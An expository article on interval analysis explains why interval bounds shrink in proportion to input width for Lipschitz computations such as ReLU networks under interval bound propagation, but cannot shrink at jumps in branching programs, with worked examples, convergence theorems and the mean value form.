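# Why Interval Bounds Shrink with Input Width for Lipschitz Functions but Not for Branching Programs

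## What are interval bounds, and how are they computed for a network or a program?

Interval analysis computes guaranteed bounds on the output of a calculation for a whole set of inputs at once. Halving the width of the input set roughly halves the width of these bounds for a neural network, but it may not shrink them at all for a program with a jump, a point where an arbitrarily small change in input changes the output by a fixed amount.

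We bound a whole set because testing reaches only finitely many of its points. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers allowed small changes to an image of an eight and ran a standard attack, an optimiser that looks for the most damaging permitted change, for 200 steps with ten random restarts. The network still classified the result as an eight, but an exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify the image as a two. When no such change exists, a tight enough interval bound proves this for every permitted image.

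Ramon Moore named the field and published its first systematic book, *Interval Analysis*, in 1966. The memorial *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016) dates his idea to 1958. Others had computed with intervals before him. Alefeld and Mayer's *Interval analysis* (2000) cites a 1951 Russian book and a paper by Teruo Sunaga that already contained the general principle but drew little attention until Moore's book appeared.

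### Intervals, boxes and their arithmetic

An interval [a, b] contains every real number from a to b, and its *width* is b − a. A *box* assigns one interval to each input variable. The width of a box X, written w(X), is the largest width among its intervals, so the box with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 5] has width 3. The *range* of a function on a box is the set of values the function takes on that box. An *interval bound* is an interval that some procedure computes for the function's output on the box, and it is *sound* if it contains the whole range.

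Soundness alone is cheap, since the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity is a sound bound on anything. The *excess width* measures how far a bound overshoots: it is the width of the bound minus the width of the smallest interval that contains the range. (The range need not be an interval itself. A function that only ever returns 0 or 1 can have the range {0, 1}, and the smallest interval around that is [0, 1].)

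To compute a bound, one replaces arithmetic on numbers by arithmetic on intervals. The sum of two intervals is the set of all sums x + y with x from the first and y from the second, and the other operations follow the same pattern. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, list the formulas that result, all of which need only the endpoints:

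- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd

Subtraction gives [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], because the smallest difference comes from the smallest first number and the largest second one. For [−1, 2] · [3, 4], the products of the endpoints are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. Dividing by an interval [c, d] that does not contain zero is the same as multiplying by [1/d, 1/c]. An increasing function, such as the exponential, maps [a, b] to the interval between its values at a and b, and a decreasing one does the same with the ends swapped. If a function both rises and falls on the interval, its values at the ends may not give its range. The square of x is 1 at both ends of [−1, 1], but its range there is [0, 1], so the rule for squares depends on whether the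 interval contains zero.

By these formulas, X + Y and X − Y both have width w(X) + w(Y), so subtraction never cancels any uncertainty. A computer must round the lower end down and the upper end up, or a rounding error could push a true value outside the bound. The examples below use exact arithmetic.

### Why the bounds are sound

An *interval extension* of a function f is a function F from boxes to intervals that maps the box containing only x to the interval containing only f(x). The *natural* interval extension replaces each operation in the formula for f with its interval version.

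An interval extension F can agree with f on every point and still be unsound. For example, let f(x) = x² and let F evaluate f only at the two ends of the interval. F is correct on every single point, but on [−1, 1] it gives [1, 1] and misses all the values below 1. An interval extension is *inclusion isotonic* if, whenever one box lies inside another, it gives the inner box an interval inside the one it gives the outer box. This F is not inclusion isotonic, because the point 0 lies inside [−1, 1] but its result, 0, lies outside [1, 1].

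Soundness follows from inclusion isotonicity and the fact that F agrees with f on points. For any point x in the box X, the box containing only x lies inside X, so the interval F gives for it lies inside F(X). That interval contains exactly f(x), so f(x) is in F(X). F(X) therefore contains the whole range of f over X. Gründler and colleagues call this the Fundamental Theorem of Interval Analysis. Brucker and Stell (2025), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, proved it in Isabelle, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a proof.

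Shrinking the inputs of a natural interval extension can only remove results from its output. This holds for each interval operation, because the operation returns all the results its operands allow, and chaining operations preserves the property. Writing a function as a sequence of these operations therefore gives a sound bound without further analysis, though how tight the bound is depends on how the function is written.

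### The dependency problem

Consider f(x) = 2x − x on [0, 1]. The function equals x, so its range is [0, 1]. The natural extension first computes 2 · [0, 1] = [0, 2] and then [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. This bound has width 3 and the range has width 1, so the excess width is 2. The function can't reach −1 because that would require x = 0 in the first term and x = 1 in the second.

Interval arithmetic treats repeated uses of one variable as independent, which is called the *dependency problem*. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) has an explicit rule for the step that loses the information that these uses share one value. A formula that uses x twice must first copy it, and the rule for copying turns an interval B into the square B × B, even though the true pairs (x, x) lie only on its diagonal.

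Rewriting the formula can remove the problem. Alefeld and Mayer take x/(1 − x) on [2, 3], where the range is [−2, −3/2]. As written, the formula gives [−3, −1], which is four times too wide. For nonzero x, the same function is 1/(1/x − 1), which uses x only once, so the bound is exactly [−2, −3/2]. They cite a theorem by Moore that if a continuous function has a formula in which each variable occurs at most once, the natural extension gives the exact range. They add that not many formulas can be rearranged this way. For related reasons, van Emden and Moa insist in *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis* that expressions are not functions. An interval bound depends on the expression, so two expressions for the same function can have different bounds.

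The same thing happens in ordinary code. In *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation*, Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2026) analyse a short loop that starts at x = −4 and sets z to x · x on each pass while x is below 5. Inside the loop x lies in [−4, 4], and interval multiplication gives z the bound [−16, 16], even though no square is negative. Computing the bound separately for [−4, 0] and [0, 4] gives [0, 16] both times, which removes the negative values.

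### Lipschitz functions

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that its output changes by at most L times the change in input:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| for all x and y.

Any such L is a *Lipschitz constant* of f. When f has several inputs, the change in input means the largest change in any one of them, which matches the definition of w(X). For example, max(0, x) has Lipschitz constant 1, because its output never changes by more than x does. The step function that returns 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise is not Lipschitz. Its values at −h and 0 differ by 1 while the inputs differ by h, so L would have to be at least 1/h for every positive h, and no number is that large.

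Even without a jump, a function's bounds may not shrink in proportion to the input width. For example, the range of the square root on [0, h] has width √h, which is ten times the input width when h = 0.01. These bounds still shrink to zero as h does, but more slowly.

An interval extension F can also have a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that w(F(X)) ≤ L · w(X) for every box X in the region of interest. This constant can be larger than the function's own. The function 2x − x has constant 1, but the natural extension of this formula gives a bound of width 2w(X) + w(X) = 3w(X), so the extension has constant 3. The dependency problem makes the bound three times as wide as the true range on every box, so the bound still shrinks in proportion to the box. The convergence theorem extends this result to any computation whose steps are all Lipschitz.

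### A ReLU network on a box

A ReLU network alternates between affine maps and ReLUs (rectified linear units). An affine map takes a vector x to Wx + b, where the weight matrix W and the bias vector b are learned in training. A ReLU then replaces each entry z of the result with max(0, z). The final affine map usually has no ReLU after it.

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) runs the natural interval extension through the network one layer at a time. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. For an affine layer the new centre and radius are

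μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive. The first formula just evaluates the layer at the centre of the box. The second accounts for the worst case: the j-th input can stray from its centre by at most r_j in either direction, and its effect on the i-th output is then at most |W_ij| r_j. Each input can pick whichever direction pushes the output up, so these effects add and never cancel. A ReLU is an increasing function, so IBP applies it to the two ends. An interval that lies wholly below zero becomes 0, one wholly above zero passes through unchanged, and one that straddles zero loses its negative part.

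We can illustrate the whole procedure with a small network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both in [0, 1], and two ReLU units. The first unit receives x₁ − x₂ and the second receives x₁ + x₂ − 1. The network returns the sum of the two units' outputs.

1. The input box has centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius (0.5, 0.5).
2. After the affine map, both centres are 0 and both radii are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so each unit receives [−1, 1].
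3. The ReLUs turn both intervals into [0, 1].
4. The sum gives the output bound [0, 2].

The true range is [0, 1]. The first unit reaches 1 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the second only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so they never reach 1 together, but the box that IBP computes after the first layer includes that combination. This looseness, which comes from enclosing a tilted set in an axis-aligned box at every layer, is called the wrapping effect. For networks without ReLUs, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) traces it to taking absolute values of the weight matrices before multiplying them together instead of after. If we halve the input box around the same centre, both inputs lie in [0.25, 0.75]. The units then receive [−0.5, 0.5], the ReLUs output [0, 0.5], and the output bound is [0, 1]. Both the width of the bound and its excess over the true range have halved.

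IBP is fast. An affine layer takes two matrix multiplications, and Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. They also avoid some of the dependency problem, with little extra computation, by merging the last affine layer with the comparison between classes before computing intervals for the scores. Showing that a classifier prefers the right class to another class requires a bound on the difference between their scores. Suppose the scores are 3h and 2h, where h is a hidden unit in [0, 1]. Bounding the scores separately and then subtracting gives [−2, 3]. Subtracting first leaves h, which has the bound [0, 1], so the first score is never lower than the second.

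IBP bounds are often loose on networks that were not trained to tighten them. Gowal and colleagues made the bound part of the training objective, so that the network adapts until the bound is tight. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write that all current state-of-the-art methods for training provably robust networks combine IBP with training on adversarial examples, and that training with tighter bounds consistently does worse.

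### A program that branches

Programs add one construction to the arithmetic, the if-then-else. Interval analysis handles it with abstract interpretation, a framework dating from Cousot's work in 1977 for computing sound approximations of everything a program can do. Menezes, Manino and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers*, built such an analysis into ESBMC, a verifier for C programs. On a box, a test such as x < 10 has three possible results. It is true if the interval for x is [0, 5], false if it is [12, 20], and "maybe" if it is [5, 15].

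If the test is true or false on the whole box, the analyser evaluates only the branch that the program will take. *Constraint solving for high-level WCET analysis* (2009), a paper on the worst-case running time of programs, marks the other branch as dead code so that its values cannot affect the result. If the answer is "maybe", the analyser evaluates both branches and takes the *join* of their results, the smallest interval that contains both. The join's width is the larger upper end minus the smaller lower end.

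Before evaluating a branch, an analyser can also narrow the input to the values that reach it. Take the program that sets y to −x if x < 0 and to x otherwise, on the box [−1, 3]. The analyser narrows x to [−1, 0] in the first branch, which gives [0, 1], and to [0, 3] in the second, which gives [0, 3]. The join is [0, 3], which is exactly the range of the absolute value on this box. Without the narrowing, the first branch would give [−3, 1] and the join would be [−3, 3].

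The join rule is inclusion isotonic, because a smaller box can only eliminate branches or shrink their inputs. At a single point, the test is either true or false, so the rule also agrees with the program there. The soundness argument therefore applies to programs with branches as well as to formulas, even if the program is discontinuous.

Now let the program return 0 if x < 0 and 1 otherwise. On [0.5, 1] the test is always false, so the bound is [1, 1], which has width zero. On [−1, 1] the test can be true or false, so the bound is the join of [0, 0] and [1, 1], which is [0, 1]. The bound is still [0, 1] on [−0.5, 0.5] and on [−0.001, 0.001]. The excess width is zero on all three of these boxes, because the program returns both 0 and 1 on each.

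## Why do the bounds shrink in proportion to the box when every step is Lipschitz?

If every step of a formula is Lipschitz, each step can widen an interval by at most a constant factor, so finitely many steps multiply the width by at most some fixed number L. This L may be large, but the same L works for every box inside the starting box.

### How the constants combine

Suppose one step has an interval extension F with constant C, and the next has an extension G with constant D. Feeding the output of F to G gives

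w(G(F(X))) ≤ D · w(F(X)) ≤ D · C · w(X),

so the two steps together have constant D · C. Repeating the argument covers a chain of any length. Brucker and Stell proved this composition lemma in Isabelle.

Steps with two inputs, such as addition, need slightly more bookkeeping. Let X be the box of original inputs, and suppose the operands A and B of some step have widths of at most K₁ · w(X) and K₂ · w(X). The result then has width at most K · w(X), where K depends on the step:

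- for A + B or A − B, K = K₁ + K₂, because the widths add
- for a fixed number a times A, K = |a| · K₁
- for A · B, K = |A| · K₂ + |B| · K₁, where |A| is the largest absolute value in A
- for 1/A, if A does not contain zero, K = |1/A|² · K₁
- for a function of one variable with Lipschitz constant C and an exact interval version, K = C · K₁

The product rule holds because any two products ab and a′b′, with a, a′ in A and b, b′ in B, differ by a(b − b′) + b′(a − a′), which is at most |A| · w(B) + |B| · w(A) in absolute value.

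The rules for products and reciprocals depend on the operands, so K could vary from box to box. To get a single K, we fix a starting box X₀ and compute all the intermediate intervals on it. By inclusion isotonicity, any box inside X₀ gives intermediate intervals inside these. |A|, |B| and |1/A| are therefore no larger than on X₀, so the K for X₀ remains valid.

The proof now works through the formula from its inputs to its output. Each input variable has K = 1 and each constant has K = 0. Applying the rules one step at a time gives a number L for the whole formula such that

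w(F(X)) ≤ L · w(X) for every box X inside X₀.

The excess width can't exceed the width of the bound, so it is also at most L · w(X). It therefore falls at least in proportion to the width of the box, which is called *first-order convergence*. Alefeld and Mayer credit the theorem to Moore's 1966 book.

For example, the small ReLU network from the previous section adds the outputs of two units that receive x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1. Each unit's input has K = 2, the ReLU keeps it at 2 because its constant is 1, and the final sum has K = 4. If x₁ is in [0.85, 0.95] and x₂ in [0.35, 0.45], the units receive [0.4, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.4], and the output bound is [0.6, 1]. Its width is 0.4, exactly 4 times the box's width of 0.1. Both units are active on this box, so the network computes 2x₁ − 1 there, and the true range is only [0.7, 0.9].

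The network's own Lipschitz constant is only 2. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) proves that the tightest possible bound needs no larger constant than the function's own. A Lipschitz function is continuous, so it reaches its largest and smallest values at two points of the box. These points differ by at most w(X) in any input, so the values differ by at most the Lipschitz constant times w(X). But finding the tightest bound is NP-hard in the number of variables, as *Modal Intervals Revisited Part 2* (Goldsztejn, 2012) notes, so in practice we usually use a looser extension with a larger L.

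L can be much larger than the program's own Lipschitz constant because the constants of the steps multiply. Suppose a program replaces x with 2x − x ten times. The program returns x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but each pass triples the interval's width, so L = 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The bound still shrinks in proportion to the box, but on a box of width 0.001 it is about 59 wide.

### Cutting the box into parts

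A verifier is usually given its input box, so it can't choose a smaller one. It can instead split the box into parts, bound each part and take the join of the results.

Cut each side of X into N equal parts. Every sub-box has width w(X)/N, so its bound has width at most L · w(X)/N. Let m and M be the smallest and largest values of f on X. The lower end of the join is the lower end of the bound for some sub-box. This sub-box's bound also contains a true value of f, which is at least m, so its lower end is at least m − L · w(X)/N. By the same argument, the upper end of the join is at most M + L · w(X)/N. Adding the two overshoots gives

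excess width ≤ 2L · w(X)/N.

The factor 2 appears because the join can overshoot by the full amount at both ends, each time because of a different sub-box. On a single box, both overshoots lie within one interval of width at most L · w(X), so the factor isn't needed. Alefeld and Mayer measure the larger of the two overshoots instead of their sum, and their version has no factor 2.

With d inputs, cutting each side into N parts produces N^d boxes. To guarantee an excess width of at most ε, N must be at least 2L · w(X)/ε, so the number of boxes is about (2L · w(X)/ε)^d. Halving ε multiplies the number of boxes by 2 with one input and by 1,024 with ten.

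Jafarpour and colleagues plot the bounds that two formulas give for the same two-input function, first on the whole box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and then after cutting it into 1,024 parts. One of the function's two outputs is (x₁ + x₂)², whose range is [0, 4]. This formula gives exactly [0, 4]. The expanded formula x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² gives [0, 1] + [−2, 2] + [0, 1] = [−2, 4]. Cutting each side into 32 parts, which makes 1,024 boxes, raises the lower end of the expanded formula's bound from −2 to about −0.24. Halving the remaining error would take roughly 4,096 boxes.

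Brucker and Stell also proved the splitting theorem in Isabelle. They assume that F is an inclusion isotonic interval extension of f, that f is Lipschitz on X, and that F has a constant C on each of the N parts. The excess width is then at most 2C · w(X)/N, so the bound uses F's constant, not f's. Their refinement lemmas are about functions of one variable, so the machine-checked proof doesn't cover the version with N^d boxes.

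Sainudiin and York, in *An Auto-validating Rejection Sampler*, use the theorem to draw random samples from a probability density. Rejection sampling scatters points under a curve that lies above the density everywhere and keeps the points that fall below the density. Their program cuts the domain into pieces and uses the upper interval bound on each piece as the curve, so the curve never falls below the density. If every sub-expression of the density's formula is Lipschitz and there are W equal pieces, the share of points the sampler rejects shrinks at least as fast as 1/W.

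A large constant can make this guarantee nearly useless. Sainudiin and York sampled from the likelihood of evolutionary trees, given primate DNA. Drawing 10,000 samples took 942 seconds for three species. For four species it took about a day and a half, because the sampler rejected most points. They warn that large formulas can have extremely loose natural extensions. Simplifying the three-species formula from 29 distinct data terms to 5 made the sampler 3.7 times as efficient, although both formulas describe the same function.

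### An example: x − x² on [0, 1]

On [0, 1], the function x − x² is 0 at both ends and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at x = 1/2, so its range is [0, 1/4]. By the rules above, x has K = 1 and x² has K = 2 on [0, 1], so L = 3. The theorem therefore guarantees an excess width of at most 6/N if we cut the interval into N parts.

For even N, the excess width is exactly 2/N, a third of what the theorem allows. On a part [a, b], the natural extension gives [a − b², b − a²]. The lowest lower end is −1/N, from the last part, [1 − 1/N, 1]. The highest upper end is 1/2 + 1/N − 1/4 = 1/4 + 1/N, from the part that starts at 1/2. The join is [−1/N, 1/4 + 1/N], which overshoots the range by 1/N at each end. The two overshoots come from different parts of the interval, as in the explanation of the factor 2.

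The dependency problem makes the excess width of the natural extension exactly twice the width of the part, for any part in the right half of the interval. Alefeld and Mayer rewrite the function as 1/4 − (x − 1/2)(x − 1/2). On an interval of width w centred at 1/2, the excess width is 2w − w²/4 with the original formula and w²/4 with the new one. For w = 0.1, these are 0.1975 and 0.0025.

### The mean value form

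This rewriting depends on a lucky bit of algebra, but there is a general method that achieves the same rate. Let c be the midpoint of an interval X. By the mean value theorem of calculus, every x in X satisfies

f(x) = f(c) + (x − c) · f′(z)

for some z between c and x. We don't know z, but it lies in X, so f′(z) lies in any sound interval bound F′(X) for the derivative. The *mean value form*,

f(c) + (X − c) · F′(X),

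is therefore a sound bound for f on X. Moore introduced it in his 1966 book.

For x − x², the derivative is 1 − 2x. On a part with midpoint c and width h = 1/N, the mean value form gives the interval centred at c − c² with radius (h/2)(|1 − 2c| + h). If N is even, the highest upper end comes from the two parts that meet at 1/2. The function equals 1/4 − h²/4 at their midpoints and the radius is h², so the upper end is 1/4 + 3h²/4. The lowest lower end comes from the first and last parts and equals −h²/4. The excess width of the join is exactly h², or 1/N².

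| N | Natural extension | Excess (2/N) | Mean value form | Excess (1/N²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [−1/2, 3/4] | 1 | [−1/16, 7/16] | 1/4 |
| 4 | [−1/4, 1/2] | 1/2 | [−1/64, 19/64] | 1/16 |
| 8 | [−1/8, 3/8] | 1/4 | [−1/256, 67/256] | 1/64 |

Doubling N halves the excess of the natural extension and quarters that of the mean value form. Reducing the excess to 0.001 takes 2,000 parts with the natural extension and 32 with the mean value form.

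The mean value form has *second-order convergence*, meaning that the excess width falls at least in proportion to the square of the width of the box. This holds whenever the bound on the derivative is itself Lipschitz, a condition that Alefeld and Rokne (1981), in *On the Evaluation of Rational Functions in Interval Arithmetic*, state as w(F′(X)) ≤ β · w(X) for some constant β. The proof for an interval X of width h has two cases:

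1. If F′(X) contains zero, no number in it exceeds βh in absolute value. The bound on f then has width at most βh · h = βh², and so does its excess.
2. If F′(X) does not contain zero, let s be the smallest absolute value in it. The function rises or falls throughout X with slope at least s, so its range has width at least s · h. The bound has width at most (s + βh) · h, so the excess is again at most βh².

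The error of the mean value form is small because it is the product of two small quantities, the uncertainty about x and the uncertainty about the slope. The error of the natural extension involves only the uncertainty about x. Goldsztejn notes that the mean value form also converges at second order for functions of several variables. The required N then grows like 1/√ε instead of 1/ε, so the number of boxes grows like (1/ε)^(d/2) instead of (1/ε)^d, which is far fewer but still exponential in d.

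Second-order convergence describes how the bounds behave on small boxes, so on a particular box the mean value form can give wider bounds than the natural extension. For x² on [0, 1], the interval rule for squares gives the exact range [0, 1]. The mean value form gives 1/4 + [−1/2, 1/2] · [0, 2] = [−3/4, 5/4], which is twice as wide. It also takes more computation, because it requires a bound on the derivative. For a quotient of two polynomials, this means evaluating both polynomials and both of their derivatives on X.

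The order of convergence also depends on how one writes the formula. Moore had proposed a related *centred form*, f(c) + t(X − c), where t(y) = f(c + y) − f(c), and conjectured from examples that it always converges at second order. Hansen proved this for expressions that have y as an explicit factor of t(y). Alefeld and Rokne show why some such condition is necessary, using f(x) = (1 + x)/(2 + x) on [−r, r], where f(0) = 1/2:

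- Writing t(y) as (1 + y)/(2 + y) − 1/2 gives an excess width of 4r/(4 − r²) for r below 1, which is only first order.
- Writing t(y) as y · 1/(2(2 + y)) gives r²/(4 − r²), which is second order.

At r = 0.1 the excess widths are about 0.1 and 0.0025.

Alefeld and Mayer cite a proof by Hertling that no form does better than second order in general, though they add that special cases allow it. For functions of one variable, Hormann, Yap and Zhang reach any order in *Range Functions of Any Convergence Order and their Amortized Complexity Analysis*. Instead of using plain interval evaluation, they split f into g + R, where g is a polynomial that closely matches f on the interval and R is a small remainder. They then compute the range of g to within an error about as small as the bound on R, so the dependency problem affects only a quantity that is already tiny. For a quadratic g, the range follows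 from its values at the two ends and at its turning point. For x − x² on [0, 1], g is the whole function, and the values 0, 0 and 1/4 give the range exactly.

### Every sub-expression has to be Lipschitz

The theorem needs each step to be Lipschitz, not just the finished function. For example, √x − √x is 0 for all x ≥ 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. But on [0, h] the natural extension gives [0, √h] − [0, √h] = [−√h, √h], which has width 2√h. The ratio of this width to the box's width is 2/√h, which grows without limit as h shrinks, so no constant L works for this extension. Subtracting a step function from itself is worse, because the bound stays at [−1, 1] on any box around the jump, however small.

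Sainudiin and York therefore define their class of functions by formula, requiring every sub-expression to be Lipschitz. Hormann and colleagues, following a definition by Neumaier, also require each step to be Lipschitz on a neighbourhood of the intervals that the computation passes to it, which may be wider than the true ranges. For example, the denominator of 1/(1 + x − x²) lies between 1 and 5/4 when x is in [0, 1], so the function is Lipschitz there. But the natural extension bounds the denominator by [0, 2], which contains zero, so the division is undefined and the theorem doesn't apply. Cutting the interval in half gives the denominator the bounds [3/4, 3/2] and [1/2, 7/4], and the theorem then applies to each half.

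In Isabelle, Brucker and Stell also prove a variant of their main refinement theorem that assumes only that f is Lipschitz and drops the condition on F. For each N, it gives some L for which the excess width is at most 2L · w(X)/N. This does not guarantee convergence, because L may be different for every N, and a large enough L always exists for a single N. To guarantee first-order convergence, a single L has to work for every N. For √x − √x on [0, 1], the first of the N parts is [0, 1/N] and its bound has width 2/√N, so F's constant on the N parts is 2√N, which grows as the parts shrink and cancels much of the benefit of cutting.

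The bound for √x − √x converges, but more slowly than first order. With N equal parts, the widest bound comes from the part next to zero, so the join is [−1/√N, 1/√N] and the excess width is 2/√N. Reducing the excess to 0.02 takes 10,000 parts, whereas if the excess were 2/N, 100 parts would be enough. The square root alone has a bound of width √h on [0, h], so halving the bound requires a box four times narrower. Nesting square roots slows convergence further. The bound for √(√x) on [0, h] has width h^(1/4), which is still 0.1 when h is 0.0001.

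If every step is continuous but not necessarily Lipschitz, the bound still narrows to a single value as the box shrinks to a point, but the theorem no longer gives a rate. If a step has a jump, the bound may not narrow to a single value.

The square root fails to be Lipschitz only on intervals that reach zero. On an interval that starts at some a > 0, it is Lipschitz with constant 1/(2√a), which is 5 for a = 0.01. Cutting the interval more finely near zero can therefore restore the faster rate. If we cut [0, 1] at 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0009 and so on, so that the square roots of the cut points are 0.01 apart, the natural extension of √x − √x gives [−0.01, 0.01] on each of the 100 parts. With equal parts, we would need 10,000 to get bounds this tight everywhere.

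## Why can no sound bound shrink at a jump?

Consider again the program that returns 0 if x < 0 and 1 otherwise. In any box that contains zero and a negative number, the program returns 0 for some inputs and 1 for others. A sound interval has to contain both outputs, so its width is at least 1, however narrow the box is.

This argument uses only soundness, so it covers the natural extension, the mean value form and any future method, however much computation it uses. If a box X contains the inputs x and y, every sound interval for f on X has width at least |f(x) − f(y)|. For a Lipschitz function, this minimum width shrinks with the box. At a jump it doesn't, because every box around the jump contains two inputs whose outputs differ by at least a fixed amount.

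The bound has to be wide only when the box contains inputs from both sides of the jump. On [0, 0.5] the program always returns 1, so [1, 1] is sound. On [−0.5, 0] it returns 0 for the negative inputs and 1 at 0, so the bound has to be [0, 1]. Splitting a box exactly at the jump therefore still leaves one piece with a wide bound, because a box includes its endpoints.

### The oscillation of a function

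The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Oscillation of a function* defines the *oscillation* of f on a set as the least upper bound of f's values there minus their greatest lower bound. On a box, this is the width of the smallest interval that contains the range, so no sound bound can be narrower. The definition uses least upper bounds instead of maxima because a function with jumps may not reach its extremes. For example, x minus its integer part gets arbitrarily close to 1 on [0, 1] but never equals 1.

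The oscillation *at a point* x is the greatest lower bound of the oscillations on all neighbourhoods of x. A smaller box can't have a larger oscillation, so this is the number that the widths of the best possible bounds approach as we shrink a box around x. Some examples:

- The step program has oscillation 1 at zero and 0 everywhere else.
- A program that returns 1 if x is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise, also has oscillation 1 at zero. Random testing would almost certainly never find the 1, but a sound bound has to include it.
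- The function sin(1/x), with the value 0 at x = 0, has oscillation 2 at zero. It takes every value from −1 to 1 in every box around zero, so the output has no single value on either side to jump between.

The tightest sound bounds shrink to f(x) exactly when f is continuous at x. If f is continuous at x, then for any ε > 0, every output on a small enough box around x lies within ε of f(x). The tightest bound on that box therefore lies inside [f(x) − ε, f(x) + ε], so the bounds shrink to f(x). If f is not continuous at x, then there is some ε > 0 such that every box around x contains a y with |f(y) − f(x)| ≥ ε. A sound bound on the box must contain both f(x) and f(y), so its width is at least ε.

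Van Emden and Moa prove the first half in a different way, which also shows where a jump breaks the proof. They take a nested sequence of boxes that shrinks to x and ask which outputs y are in the range of f on every box. For any such y, each box contains a point where f equals y. These points converge to x, so f(x) = y by continuity, and f(x) is the only output in every range. For the step program at zero, the output 0 is also in every range, because every box around zero contains negative inputs, where the program returns 0. These inputs converge to zero, but the program returns 1 there, so the continuity step fails.

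At a discontinuity, the best bounds shrink to an interval rather than a single number. Anguelov, in *An Introduction to Some Spaces of Interval Functions*, studies the operator that replaces f(x) with this limit interval at every x. The lower end of the interval is the limit of the greatest lower bound of f within a distance δ of x as δ goes to zero, and the upper end is the corresponding limit of the least upper bound. For the step program, the result is [0, 0] at negative x, [0, 1] at zero and [1, 1] at positive x, which fills in the vertical segment missing from the graph. The width of the limit interval is the oscillation of f at x. Anguelov proves that if the operator leaves a single-valued function unchanged, the function is continuous.

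### Convergent box functions

Algorithm designers who use interval bounds often make shrinking part of the definition. Sichetti, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Order Continuous Geometrical Validity*, call a sound interval function *convergent* if the width of the bound goes to zero whenever the width of the input set does. Zhang and Yap (2025), in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem*, require a "box form" G of a function g to be sound and to satisfy G(B₁), G(B₂), … → g(p) whenever the boxes B₁, B₂, … converge to a point p. *Isotopic Arrangement of Simple Curves* (2020) requires this convergence only for boxes that converge monotonically.

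A function with a jump has no convergent box function under any of these definitions. The tightest bound always lies inside the computed one, so if the computed bounds shrank to a single number, the tightest ones would too, and the function would have to be continuous. Conversely, for a continuous function on a closed, bounded region, the box function that returns the exact range is convergent. The bounds can shrink at any speed under these definitions, so the square root has a convergent box function even though its bounds near zero shrink more slowly than the box.

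Sichetti and colleagues need convergence because their algorithm repeatedly subdivides its domain. It checks whether the pieces of a simulated elastic body turn inside out as they deform, which happens when a certain polynomial goes negative. If the bounds on the polynomial's minimum over a region contain zero, the test is inconclusive and the algorithm subdivides the region further. Convergence ensures that this process eventually settles any region where the polynomial stays away from zero. A function that jumps from −1 to 1 also stays away from zero, but the bounds on its range over any box around the jump contain zero, however small the box.

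A bound's excess width is how much wider it is than the exact range. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) states that the natural interval extension converges to the exact range as the box shrinks, which is true if every operation in the formula is continuous. The step program's bound has zero excess width on every box, but it doesn't shrink at the jump because the range itself doesn't shrink there.

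### The same fact in domain theory

Domain theory treats a set of possible values as partial information, and a smaller set as more information. In *A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) apply it to maps from input sets to output sets. They call such a map *robust* if it is continuous in the sense that the output set grows as little as we like when we enlarge the input set by a small enough amount.

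A classifier returns one of finitely many labels. Zhou and colleagues show that a classifier on a box is discontinuous if it returns more than one label. If it were continuous, it would divide the box into separate open regions, one for each label, which is impossible because a box is connected. Zhou and colleagues also prove that any sound and robust map for such a classifier returns several labels for at least one input.

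Their example is a classifier on [−1, 1] that returns c₁ for inputs up to and including zero and c₂ for positive inputs. The tightest robust map returns only c₁ for negative inputs, only c₂ for positive inputs, and both labels at zero, although the classifier itself returns only c₁ there.

An interval extension instead agrees with f at every point but may not be robust. For the step program, it returns [1, 1] at zero and [0, 1] on every box around zero. Enlarging the input from a point to a tiny box widens the output by 1, which can't happen with a robust map. A sound map can be robust and also agree with f at every point only if f is continuous.

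The tightest robust map returns several labels only on the boundaries between classes, which usually have zero volume. Zhou and colleagues note that it is an open problem whether a computer can calculate this map in general. Practical methods use looser maps, which may return several labels on a region with positive volume. If the network's output is a number instead of a label and its activation functions are Lipschitz, the tightest robust map returns a single value at every point. Bounds on a network's scores can therefore shrink even where bounds on the label it picks can't.

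### A jump and a steep slope

A continuous function can imitate the step closely. The network

ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1)

returns 0 for x ≤ 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.001 and stays at 1 after that. On a box of width w centred at zero, the first unit outputs [0, 500w]. The second outputs [0, 500w − 1] if 500w is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. IBP then subtracts the two intervals.

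| Width of box | Network's range | IBP bound | Width of IBP bound | Width of program's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0, 1] | [−49, 50] | 99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | [0, 1] | [−4, 5] | 9 | 1 |
| 0.001 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.05] | 0.05 | 1 |

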